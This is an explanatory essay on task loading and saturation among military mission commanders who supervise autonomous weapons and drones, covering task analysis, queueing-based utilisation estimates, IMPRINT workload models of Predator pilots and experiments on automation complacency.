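# Task saturation in military mission commanders and the delegation of decisions to automated systems

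## What are task loading and task saturation, and what does a mission commander do?

Task saturation occurs when a person's tasks demand more than the person can give, so some are done late, some badly and some not at all. The term is common among pilots, but it now matters well beyond aviation because armed forces rely on mission commanders to catch the mistakes of automated systems. A mission commander is responsible for carrying out one military mission, directs people and machines, and answers to a higher headquarters. If software picks the wrong target or sends an aircraft the wrong way, the commander should notice and step in.

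But the commander must also monitor two radio channels, decide whether to approve a route change, watch a threat, and explain to a superior why the mission is late. The system still formally counts as supervised by a human, even if the commander has not looked at it for several minutes.

More commanders will soon be in this position. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. People remain responsible, as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) holds commanders at every level accountable for its obligations on military AI.

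### The job in four settings

The most familiar kind of mission commander is the leader of an air mission. In US naval flight training, the flight schedule names one mission commander for each formation flight. That pilot makes the decisions about weather, fuel and operating areas, and keeps the job even when another aircraft takes the lead. Mission commanders have much more to do in combat. According to Army Aviation, US Army air mission commanders must interpret their commander's intent (the superior's account of what the mission has to achieve) and make tactical and operational decisions during the mission.

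Uncrewed aircraft add further to the mission commander's work. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) imagines an F-35A pilot leading an attack on enemy air defences alongside uncrewed MQ-28A Ghost Bat aircraft. A new threat appears, and a Ghost Bat recommends changing the formation and how it uses its sensors. The mission commander weighs the recommendation against the mission's priorities, sets constraints, lets the uncrewed aircraft handle small manoeuvres and keeps the decision over lethal force. The F-35A has one seat, so the mission commander is also flying the aircraft. The other pilots report by radio, while information from the Ghost Bats appears on a display. The mission commander answers to an air operations centre, which answers to the air component commander, who runs air operations for the joint force commander. In another of Visser's scenarios,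 jamming cuts most of the link to higher command, and the pilots must judge fuel, threats and the risk to bystanders from what the cockpit shows them.

A warship's captain directs the ship in combat from the combat information centre, the compartment that houses the sensor displays and weapon controls. Operators there report aircraft, ships and submarines to watch officers. On US warships, a tactical action officer runs the watch and may hold the captain's authority to fire. The captain answers to the commander of the naval group. For air defence, the chain of authority also runs up to an area air defence commander. The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) gives this commander overall responsibility for air and missile defence across the area of operations. While directing combat, the captain must also manage the ship's navigation,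 any damage and the crew.

Automation came early to this setting because incoming missiles leave so little time. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and other platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target objects such as missiles and not people. A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defences can handle, and it can also push the captain into task saturation.

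The job of supervising uncrewed aircraft is still changing. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, describe three roles in an uncrewed-aircraft crew. A vehicle operator monitors the aircraft's health and path, a sensor operator monitors the quality of the data it collects, and the mission commander monitors the mission, the airspace and the performance of the other two. They report that the US military plans to have one supervisor, with a set of automated tools, take over all three roles for several vehicles and several missions at once. Software would then replace the people who used to report to the mission commander. Using more software to do the monitoring would give the supervisor another system to watch.

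The operator of a robot swarm gives orders to the whole group. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, built a system in which the operator turns the mission's objectives into tactics, and software breaks each tactic into movements for individual robots. One user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles with it in a November 2021 field exercise. A swarm operator typically answers to the commander of the unit that the swarm supports. That commander may want a building searched, for example, but has little interest in how the robots divide up the rooms.

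The head of a targeting cell works in a headquarters, usually out of danger, and rarely has the title of mission commander, but the position has much the same structure. Intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and legal advisers report to the head of the cell, who puts targets forward for attack. Above the cell are the operations centre, the air component commander and then the joint force commander. The U.S. Air Force notes in its manual that many of the centre's activities need approval from a higher level, so the head of the cell spends time waiting for people above as well as below. The pace varies with the kind of work. The U.S. Air Force's *Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, which staff plan ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan.

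Attention is the scarce resource in all four jobs, though they look very different. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) advises commanders to work out where their "limited time" and personal intervention will do the most good. The advice is meant for commanders well above a flight leader, but it applies to flight leaders too. Automation makes the advice harder to follow, because a commander who supervises a machine has to guess in advance which of its actions will need checking.

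### Load, capacity and awareness

*Task loading* is the number, timing and difficulty of the tasks a person must do in a given period. A flight leader who must answer a controller, approve a route and check the formation's fuel within one minute has a heavier task loading than one who has ten minutes for the same three tasks.

*Workload* is the share of a person's mental capacity that their tasks take up. It depends on the person as well as the tasks. A routine radio call takes up little of an officer's capacity when they are rested, but much more when they have been awake for twenty hours.

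*Task saturation* occurs when the demands on a person exceed what they can handle. For example, a captain who hears a report of a new contact while answering the group commander might mean to ask where the contact came from, but never do it. The forgotten task may not be the least important one.

*Supervisory control* means directing a machine by setting goals, watching its behaviour and stepping in when needed, without steering it continuously. For example, a drone supervisor might draw a search area on a map, check the aircraft's track every few minutes and redirect it when it drifts. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which the operator interacts with a computer "intermittently". Most of the difficulty comes from the gaps between these interactions, which free the commander for other work but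 also mean that an error can grow unnoticed.

*Situational awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Cummings and colleagues follow the engineer Mica Endsley in treating these as three separate levels. A supervisor may see that an uncrewed aircraft has less fuel than planned, understand that a headwind is the cause, and foresee that the aircraft will not reach its landing field. A supervisor who is short of time can notice the low fuel without working out its cause or what will happen next.

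The difference between task loading and workload explains why the same mission can saturate one commander and leave another with time to spare. Suppose four requests arrive within two minutes, and each needs a decision. An experienced commander who takes 20 seconds over each finishes in 80 seconds and has 40 left to look at the machines. A newer commander who takes 35 seconds over each has 140 seconds of work to fit into 120, so either the last decision is late or one of the four is rushed, and there is no time left to look at the machines. A bad night's sleep could slow the experienced commander to the same pace.

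This arithmetic simplifies real cases. Cummings and colleagues consider the saturation point hard to predict because it depends on factors including the task, the level of automation, the tempo of operations, training and experience. A claim that "one commander can supervise this system" is therefore incomplete without details of which commander, their training and their other duties.

Too little work also hurts performance, which Cummings and colleagues depict as best at moderate workloads and poor at both extremes. They list boredom among the problems that a poorly chosen level of automation can cause. They also note that military operations tend to consist of long quiet stretches and short bursts of intense activity. The commander has to understand the new situation just as decisions start to arrive, so the average workload over a mission can seem manageable even when the workload in the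 few minutes that matter is unmanageable.

### Approving, vetoing and setting limits in advance

A commander can take part in a machine's decisions in three ways, and they respond very differently to overload.

In the first, which human-factors researchers call management by consent, the commander approves each action before the machine takes it. Every proposal adds a task to the commander's queue, and if the commander is too busy to answer, the machine does not act. This is good when the machine has proposed firing at something doubtful, but bad when a missile is seconds away.

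Under management by exception, the machine announces an action and then carries it out unless the commander objects in time. The appeal is that this takes less attention, but it also means that silence permits the action instead of blocking it. The action goes ahead whether a silent commander has examined and accepted it or never saw the announcement, and the log may well be the same in both cases unless someone recorded where the commander was looking.

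The commander can also set limits in advance (an area, a period, a kind of target) and let the machine act within them. Most of the work then happens before the mission, when there is usually more time to think, but some can still arise during it. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A request for input adds a new task at a time the commander did not choose.

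The step from one form to the next can be small. Cook and Smallman illustrate this with software that monitors an aircraft's engine and other systems, using a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous. At the middle step, the software passes selected abnormal readings to the supervisor, who approves or dismisses each alert. One step up, the software decides which readings matter, and the supervisor has a fixed time to dismiss them. At the top step, the supervisor can neither review nor dismiss anything. A single mission can also mix the forms. Visser's F-35A pilot sets limits for the Ghost Bats' manoeuvres but keeps personal control over lethal force.

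Commanders already set limits in advance for human subordinates. The U.S. Air Force uses the term "conditions-based authorities" for powers that a plan grants to a subordinate commander, often for a limited time. It warns that too little authority tempts subordinates to exceed their limits, while too much can produce uncoordinated operations. A capable subordinate can recognise when an order no longer fits the situation and report back, but software will do so only if its designers foresaw the situation or gave it some way to detect that it can't handle it.

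Public debate usually describes human control of weapons in terms of a "loop". With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for a person to decide. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", the machine selects and attacks targets unaided. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* uses these labels to explain the US categories, which it says depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon classed as "supervised" is therefore supervised in practice only to the extent that the operator is able to watch it and intervene at the time.

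US policy also does not require a person in the loop. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a human decision about how, when, where and why to use a weapon can satisfy this requirement, after which the weapon may operate autonomously. The human check may therefore end before the weapon encounters its target.

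### Autonomous systems and decision aids

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that operators supervise and can override. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The weapon may still track the target, time the shot and home in without the operator approving each step.

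A decision aid sorts information or recommends an action but, at least formally, leaves the decision to a person. A program that ranks possible targets for the head of a targeting cell is a decision aid, whereas a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles once the crew has switched it on is an autonomous system. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover a ranking program that isn't part of a weapon.

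The placement of that border is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The software that fuses the data and picks the targets would then count as part of the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter wording within the existing scheme and says that people routinely conflate the current terms. The White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of June 2026 and a review every year after that, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

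The CSIS argument is stronger when the commander is heavily loaded. A head of cell who has ten minutes for each recommendation can ask where it came from and reject it, but the same person with ten seconds will mostly accept it, so the program has in effect made the choice. A program can also shape a decision by showing only some of the data, because the person cannot check the rest, however much time they have.

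### Where the load comes from

Some of a commander's load consists of the radio calls, approvals, fuel checks and reports that the mission requires even when everything goes to plan. A job task analysis, a systematic list of what a job requires, can set out most of these tasks beforehand.

A second source is timing. Tasks that are easy one at a time can overwhelm a commander when they arrive together. In combat, one event often creates several tasks at once. For example, an unexpected radar contact can set off an alert from the machine, a question from a wingman and a change of route within a few seconds.

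The third source is the chain of command. Superiors ask for updates, change priorities and withhold approvals, and a commander can put off a subordinate's call far more easily than a general's. Their demands take up time and can also shift the commander's attention. For example, a superior who keeps asking whether the target is still there draws attention away from whether it was the right target to begin with.

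## How is a commander's job broken into tasks and its load calculated?

Analysts can estimate a commander's load before the system the commander will supervise exists. They list the tasks, estimate how long each one takes and add up the times. More elaborate models also score how demanding each task is and how much the tasks interfere with each other. Most of the problems come from the list, because the total leaves out any task that the analysts did not include.

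### Listing and timing the tasks

A job task analysis starts with a scenario, because the workload of a task such as "supervise four uncrewed aircraft" cannot be calculated until someone specifies where the aircraft are going, what they are looking for, who else is on the radio and what goes wrong. The scenario should include the busiest few minutes that the commander could plausibly face.

The analyst then lists the commander's duties, such as keeping the aircraft safe or keeping headquarters informed, and splits each duty into tasks with a recognisable beginning and end. For each task, the analyst records the trigger, duration, frequency, standard and consequences of failure. The trigger shows whether the commander or someone else chooses when the task happens. The standard largely determines the duration, because glancing at an aircraft's position is much quicker than comparing it with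 the plan. The consequences of failure show which tasks would be worst to drop.

Here is an imaginary example, covering ten minutes in which a commander supervises four uncrewed aircraft.

| Task | Trigger | Duration | Times in 600 s | Standard | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check one aircraft's status | The commander's own routine | 45 s | 4 | Compare position, fuel and sensor picture with the plan | An error grows unnoticed |
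| Answer a radio call | A controller or ground unit calls | 15 s | 6 | Reply correctly the first time | Others act on old information |
| Approve a route change | The software proposes a route | 60 s | 2 | Check the route against threats and airspace | An aircraft flies into danger |
| Answer headquarters | A superior calls | 50 s | 0 at first, then 3 | Report accurately | The superior decides on bad information |

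The last step is to lay the tasks on a timeline. Suppose a status check starts at 4:00, the software proposes a new route at 4:10, and a ground unit radios at 4:20. The check lasts until 4:45. If the commander then takes the radio call, they can't start reviewing the route until 5:00 and don't answer until 6:00, almost two minutes after the software proposed it.

Analysts have a lot of freedom in how they break a commander's job into tasks and calculate its load. *Review of methods to identify the critical job-tasks*, which deals with the emergency services, reports that no published guidelines explain how to conduct a job task analysis and that the best method depends on the purpose of the analysis.

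When software does part of the work, the analyst has to list the software's tasks too. In *There's no "I" in HAT*, Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues adapt a method for human teams to human-agent teaming (HAT). Analysts describe all the team's tasks, list the human and machine tasks separately, and add whatever each member does to help the others. They then work out which tasks depend on each other and which are critical, identify the skills the critical tasks require, and match those skills to the team's tasks and goals. The dependencies matter most for a commander's load. Handing route planning to software, for example, removes one task but creates another, because someone now has to judge the software's routes.

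Task durations can come from recordings. Remigereau, Darses and colleagues (2024), in *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment*, studied French infantry squad leaders through 27 interviews and 32 hours of film from training. The interviews yielded 17 typical high-load situations, such as losing the radio link or caring for the wounded. They cut the film to 12 hours showing those situations and marked when each task started and ended, allowing tasks to overlap. Their 15 types of task include receiving an order and reporting, so contact with superiors counts as work.

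Filming is expensive, so many analysts ask experts for estimates instead. Machuca (2012), in *Streamlining the Change-Over Protocol for the RPA Mission Intelligence Coordinator*, studied shift changes in the crew of the Predator, a remotely piloted US aircraft. The mission intelligence coordinator passes information between the crew and everyone outside it. Machuca listed each fact that an incoming coordinator needs, redesigned the handover and simulated the old and new versions. The new version took as little as a third of the time. However, Machuca lacked the resources to time real handovers and used expert estimates for the durations in both simulations, so the size of the saving depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

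### The thinking inside a task

A timeline shows that a commander spends 60 seconds on a route change, but not how the commander uses that time. One commander might compare the route with the latest threat reports, while another looks at the map without much attention and approves the change. A cognitive task analysis tries to find out what a good decision involves. Analysts watch experienced people work and ask them what they noticed, what they had to remember and what would have changed their minds.

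Knisely, Joyner and Vaughn-Cooke (2021) report in *Cognitive task analysis and workload classification* that cognitive task analysis has more than 100 varieties. Their version starts with an ordinary task analysis of a control-room operator who watches an automated system. The operator monitors the system, receives an alert, responds with keyboard and mouse, and monitors the result. The researchers then break each of these four steps into smaller parts. Receiving an alert, for example, includes detecting sights, sounds and vibrations. Just to detect the sounds, the operator must perceive a signal, recall how to tell signals apart, pick out a voice or a beep, and hold the pattern in memory.

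An analyst could split tasks indefinitely, so the depth has to depend on the question. If operators seem to lose time searching for the right button, the analysis must go deep enough to isolate the search. Knisely and colleagues also rank the mental steps on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education that runs from recalling facts to judging value, and predict more workload at the higher levels. This seems doubtful for experts, since a captain might recognise a threat at a glance and then struggle to recall its track number. The researchers treat the ranking as a hypothesis and describe how to test it by experiment.

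For a commander who supervises software, the most useful product of such an analysis is probably a list of the cues that would reveal an error. For example, if a safe decision about a route depends on knowing that an enemy radar moved an hour ago, the display has to show that move.

### Jobs that do not exist yet

Cook and Smallman wanted to analyse the work of a future supervisor of several uncrewed vehicles, but could not observe a job that did not yet exist. They assumed that the core work would stay the same while the division of labour changed, and interviewed 27 experts, 11 of whom had served as mission commanders. Six experts reviewed a grid of roles and tasks, which the researchers had first laid out in sticky notes so that people would feel free to rearrange it. Thirteen from a commercial drone supplier then used coloured highlighters to mark how people and software divide each task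 now, and how they ideally should in about 20 years. The last eight, from a US Air Force training site, worked on the information that people and software would need to exchange.

This is a sensible start, but the experts know today's job and are guessing about software that nobody has written. The grid also lists tasks without their durations, which researchers can get only by building a simulation and putting people in it. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes one route from interviews to simulation. Researchers interviewed seven Predator pilots and 12 people who knew the sensor and planning jobs, then arranged what they learned into a hierarchy of mission goals. US Air Force scientists used this hierarchy to design an artificial reconnaissance task for experiments.

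The choice of scenarios matters even more for a future job, because people are likely to imagine a new system working. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) considers future US Army helicopter pilots, who will also direct small uncrewed aircraft and act as mission managers. It draws the pilots' likely mental tasks from earlier cognitive task analyses and recommends testing new aids in a range of realistic scenarios, including difficult and unusual ones.

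### Utilisation and the queue

Once the tasks have durations, the simplest measure of load is utilisation:

Utilisation = time busy with tasks ÷ time available

In the ten-minute example, the four status checks take 180 seconds, the six radio calls 90 and the two route changes 120. That makes 390 seconds out of 600, or 65%. Three calls from headquarters add 150 seconds. The total is then 540 seconds, or 90%, which apparently leaves the commander a minute to spare.

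The spare minute is misleading because tasks don't wait politely for the previous one to end. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* treats the supervisor's work as a flow of tasks through a system, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how long each task takes to get through. Suppose that tasks arrive at random, that the commander handles one at a time, and that durations follow an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. Let *u* be the utilisation and *s* the mean task time. A new task then finds an average of *u*/(1 − *u*) tasks ahead of it, and each needs *s* seconds on average. Adding the *s* seconds for the new task itself gives:

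Mean completion time = *s* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Without the calls from headquarters, the 12 tasks take an average of 32.5 seconds each, so the mean completion time is 32.5 ÷ 0.35, or about 93 seconds. With the calls, there are 15 tasks averaging 36 seconds each, and the mean completion time is 36 ÷ 0.10, or 360 seconds. The calls add 38% to the commander's work and nearly quadruple the mean completion time. The average number of tasks in progress or waiting rises from about two to nine.

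These figures are a poor forecast for any particular ten minutes. The 360 seconds is a long-run average, and a commander who started with nothing waiting would have to work at this rate for hours before the queue grew to match it. The exponential distribution also overstates the averages. If every task took exactly the time in the table, they would be about 72 and 237 seconds. But combat tasks tend to arrive in bursts, which cause longer waits than random arrivals do.

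The formula also does not account for rank. Most officers would answer a superior first. If the commander does so, and tasks take exactly the time in the table, calls from headquarters wait an average of 27 seconds and all other tasks wait about 268. Those other tasks include the status checks, which are how the commander would discover a problem with an aircraft.

Real commanders can also hurry, combine tasks, hand them to someone else or forget them. The formula includes none of this, and it treats the commander as equally efficient at 65% and 90% utilisation. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment in which 74 people supervised simulated vehicles of different kinds. When utilisation was high, people not only had more tasks to get through but were also slower to switch attention to the next vehicle,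 so vehicles waited longer. Adding this slowdown to a computer simulation made it reproduce the results more accurately and improved its predictions for other combinations of vehicles.

### Scoring the demands on eyes, ears and hands

Utilisation counts a minute of reading and a minute of listening as the same load. Yet people can often listen while they steer, but can hardly read two messages at once. The usual explanation is multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed. According to the theory, people have partly separate mental resources for seeing and hearing, for words and spatial information, and for perceiving and acting, and they perform worse when tasks compete for the same resource. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* (2026) still uses the theory to explain workload in control rooms.

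The US military applies this idea in IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), a program from the Army Research Laboratory. The analyst enters the tasks, their durations and what triggers them, and scores each task from 0 to 7 on each channel it uses, such as vision, hearing, speech, thought and hand movement. The program then simulates the mission. At each moment, it adds the scores of all tasks in progress to penalties for conflicts within and between channels, which gives a total without units.

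*Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011) gives examples from a model of a Predator pilot. Updating an aircraft's course scores 12 and a spoken exchange scores 4. If the exchange happens during the update, the model adds a penalty of 7.3, for a total of 23.3. Penalties grow quickly when tasks need the same channel. When three chat messages arrive while the pilot is following a moving target, the task demands are 33.6 and trying to read everything at once adds a conflict penalty of 72.2, for a total of 105.8.

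### The 2011 model of Predator pilots

McGrogan and Schneider wrote their thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology when the US Air Force was short of drone pilots and wanted to know whether one pilot could fly several aircraft. The Predator's pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, with help from a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator. In the proposed scheme, each aircraft would keep its own sensor operator and coordinator, so a pilot with four aircraft would have eight crew members to talk to, as well as anyone who called from outside the crews.

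The task list came from an earlier study that interviewed and observed Predator crews. The researchers corrected errors in that study's flow chart, and ten experienced pilots from the North Dakota Air National Guard reviewed the tasks, durations and difficulties. Communications arrived at random, but more often in busy phases. Three-quarters were chat messages, which the pilot mostly read, and the rest were voice. Each message could prompt a reply, so conversations formed.

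The model divides work into quiet and "dynamic" phases. In quiet phases, the aircraft is in transit or watches a fixed place, and the pilot only occasionally adjusts its course. In dynamic phases, it may follow a vehicle or watch over troops in a firefight, and the pilot flies with stick and throttle while many messages arrive. Pilots told the researchers that dynamic work took their whole attention even with one aircraft, and that they had to pass some communications to the rest of the crew.

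To set the saturation threshold, the researchers simulated one pilot flying one aircraft through 12 hours of dynamic work. The workload score stayed below 58.3 for 90% of the time. They rounded this to 60, a value earlier IMPRINT models had also used. They assumed that above 60 the pilot would have to delay or delegate tasks or risk harming the mission.

They then simulated shifts of about two and a half to four hours, first with all the aircraft on quiet surveillance and then with one aircraft doing about half an hour of dynamic work.

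| Aircraft per pilot | Quiet shift: time above 60 | Quiet shift: peak score | One dynamic event: time above 60 | One dynamic event: peak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33 | 2.6% | 107 |
| 2 | 0% | 60 | 5.9% | 179 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 188 | 18.0% | 234 |
| 4 | 21.5% | 385 | 29.3% | 351 |

With two quiet aircraft, the work mostly fills time the pilot would otherwise have free. With four, tasks start to conflict, and the pilot spends over 21% of the shift above the threshold even though nothing unusual has happened. The single-aircraft pilot in the 12-hour dynamic mission was above it 9.5% of the time. Conflict accounts for about 60% of the score when two piloting tasks overlap and 75% when three do.

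McGrogan and Schneider concluded that a pilot could manage three aircraft if all of them stayed quiet, but only two if one might need half an hour of dynamic work. Most dynamic events arise without warning during quiet surveillance, so the relevant limit is two. Two simultaneous dynamic events pushed some workload peaks to ten times the threshold. A spare pilot could take over an aircraft, but would know little about its mission and have no time for a proper briefing.

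Each additional aircraft per pilot also saves fewer pilots than the one before. In a separate simulation that ignored workload, the number of pilots fell by 45% with two aircraft each, 60% with three and 67% with four. The fourth aircraft would save few additional pilots but cause most of the saturation in a quiet shift.

Communications caused the highest peaks. When the researchers removed them from a long run with four aircraft, the average score fell by 23 points and the maximum by 622. The model makes the pilot do every task as soon as it arrives, but a real pilot would read one message and leave the others. A peak therefore shows how much work would be late or lost, rather than a load that a person could experience. This is serious if an unread message identifies the target as a friendly vehicle.

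The percentages for whole shifts also understate the workload outside handovers. A pilot has to take over and hand back each aircraft separately, which takes about 24 minutes per aircraft and scores low on workload. In a more complicated mission with four aircraft, these handovers filled 40% of the time, and workload was above the threshold for 36% of the remaining time.

### How much to trust the numbers

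The threshold of 60 is less precise than it looks. McGrogan and Schneider set it at the 90th percentile of a mission that pilots called very hard, and another percentile would have changed every figure for time above the threshold. They did not measure whether pilots make more mistakes above it. Chance also affects the results, since the quiet shift with four aircraft reached a higher peak than the one with a dynamic event. The pilots found the results for one aircraft realistic, but the results for two, three and four are extrapolations that the researchers had no human data to check. I trust the ranking of the conditions, and the finding that overlap makes load grow faster than the number of aircraft, much more than any single percentage.

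Experiments support parts of the approach. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* reports that people monitoring and refuelling simulated aircraft performed much worse with five aircraft than with three, and much worse again with seven. Mekdeci and Cummings (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators*, simulated teams of operators, varying the team's structure and the time between events. Their model matched the measured results in all four conditions, though they wanted more data before relying on its predictions. Knisely and colleagues cite an earlier study that checked scores for visual, auditory, cognitive and motor demand against a workload questionnaire, but note that people filled in the questionnaire only afterwards.

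None of this establishes where saturation begins. Some later research assumes that IMPRINT's output is correct. For example, *Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions* (2022) used IMPRINT's workload values as the "ground truth" for training an algorithm that assesses workload. If such an algorithm agrees with IMPRINT, that shows only that it learned to reproduce IMPRINT's values, and both could be wrong about the workload of the person at the console.

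Adding up the load of separate tasks may also overlook a commander's ability to multitask. Remigereau and colleagues built a simulation from their analysis of squad leaders and found that performance on several tasks at once did not seem to depend on skill at the individual tasks. They suggest that multitasking is a separate ability. If so, two commanders who take the same time on each task could cope very differently when the tasks coincide. The pattern of load matters too. Knisely and colleagues report an experiment in which performance was associated with how workload changed, and was worse with sudden large spikes and better with a steady, raised workload.

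Analysts easily overlook demands from superiors because they tend to start from the machine and the tasks it creates. Cook and Smallman's grid has columns for monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding, but none for reporting to headquarters. McGrogan and Schneider include messages from outside the crew, but their model doesn't separate urgent messages from routine ones, so a general's question about the target can count the same as a weather update. In the ten-minute example, leaving out headquarters gives a utilisation of 65% instead of the true 90%.

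Continuous monitoring is a harder problem because it has no clear beginning or end. The Predator model gives a score of zero whenever the pilot has no separate task to do, and with one quiet aircraft zero is the most common score. McGrogan and Schneider warn that the pilot is still watching the aircraft and planning ahead during this time, so they call it "untasked" rather than "idle". Each extra aircraft uses up some of that time while adding more to watch. Entering monitoring as a task that never stops doesn't help either, because utilisation would then be 100% before any other task was added.

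A better approach is to estimate how quickly an error could do harm and count monitoring as regular checks at that interval. The commander in the example makes four status checks in ten minutes, one for each aircraft. If the commander has to catch an error within five minutes, each aircraft needs two checks in those ten minutes. The eight checks take 360 seconds, which raises utilisation to 95% before headquarters calls and 120% afterwards.

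## What happens to the monitoring of automation when other tasks pile up?

An analyst can put a status check for every aircraft on the timeline, but the commander still has to carry it out. When other work arrives, people tend to shorten, delay or stop their checks of automated systems. *Automation complacency* means checking a system less than its error rate warrants. In the best-known experiments, the people who did this were busy attending to other tasks, although the word "complacency" suggests laziness.

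### How attention fails under load

Tasks that need the same sense interfere with each other, as multiple resource theory predicts. Monitoring is badly affected because it is mostly visual, as are maps, messages and sensor video. Moving some of the information to another sense can help. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many experiments) in which adding touch signals improved performance most when workload was high. Using another sense helps less when two tasks require the same kind of thinking, such as judging a route while working out what to tell headquarters.

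Pressure also narrows attention. A review for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), describes a study in which pilots decided faster but less accurately when time was short. They relied on the most conspicuous cues and did not use others. This works well enough when the most conspicuous problem is also the most important, but a commander dealing with a flashing missile warning may not notice that an uncrewed aircraft has turned towards the wrong village.

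People can even miss changes that happen in plain view, which psychologists call change blindness, so a commander may not know about a change that the display showed. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues review, participants supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle while looking for targets, planning routes and answering messages. Occasionally, the icon of a target they had already found jumped elsewhere on the map. They seldom noticed, especially if the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment.

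Interruptions can also make people forget what they meant to do. A commander who plans to check a drifting aircraft again in a minute has only memory to rely on, and may forget after a radio call. In a simulation of Tomahawk cruise missile control, instant messages drew people's attention away from the missiles and left them less aware of the situation when they returned. Chen and colleagues also report that switching tasks slowed responses by several seconds in a robot game. They draw on a psychological model to argue that interruptions are most disruptive while someone is forming a plan or judging how it turned out.

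Commanders drop some tasks because nothing reminds them. If they skip a check on an aircraft that seems healthy, nothing alerts them, whereas a controller who gets no answer calls again and an unapproved route stays on the screen.

### Why checks on a reliable machine are among the first to go

Monitoring a normally reliable machine occupies the commander's eyes, rarely turns up anything striking, and depends on the commander remembering to look. Nothing alerts the commander when the monitoring stops. In a 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation, Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect monitoring, along with the automation's reliability and consistency.

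Reliable automation makes skipped checks seem harmless. Suppose routing software makes a serious error once in every 200 checks, at random. A commander who skips one check has a 99.5% chance of missing nothing, and one who skips 50 in a row still has a 78% chance. The commander is therefore likely to conclude from experience that the checks are a waste of time, until a skipped check lets a serious error through.

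Skipping a check can also be the right decision. If a radio call might stop friendly forces from firing on each other, the commander should answer it before checking an automated system that is probably working correctly. An experiment that counts only missed errors therefore cannot show whether a person was complacent or reasonably put a more urgent task first.

Better software may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues report that people are more likely to accept wrong advice from highly accurate aids, because they hardly expect errors. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2020 report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues expect future systems to make fewer but more complicated errors. A commander would then have less practice at catching errors and need more awareness to understand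 each one.

Alarms help only if they are accurate. When an alarm system often misses problems, people watch the underlying data more closely and do worse at their other tasks. When it often raises false alarms, they become less willing to act on it. Some of the experiments that Chen and colleagues review found that false alarms did more harm overall than misses.

### Two experiments from the 1990s

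The link between complacency and multitasking goes back to *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In that study, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

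When people also had two other simple tasks to do, those monitoring a routine with constant reliability were much worse after about 20 minutes at detecting its failures than those monitoring a routine whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed, so the extra tasks evidently made the difference. This should worry a commander, who has far more than two simple tasks and whose missions usually last longer than 20 minutes.

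*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) examines what happens when automation takes over decisions. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies specialists' rules to a problem, and had varying degrees of control over the decisions. When the expert system failed, people with low situational awareness took longer to decide. The degree of control participants had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

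The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who plans a route has to work out where the threats are, but someone who reviews a finished route can accept it without doing so. When the software fails, the reviewer has to start from the beginning.

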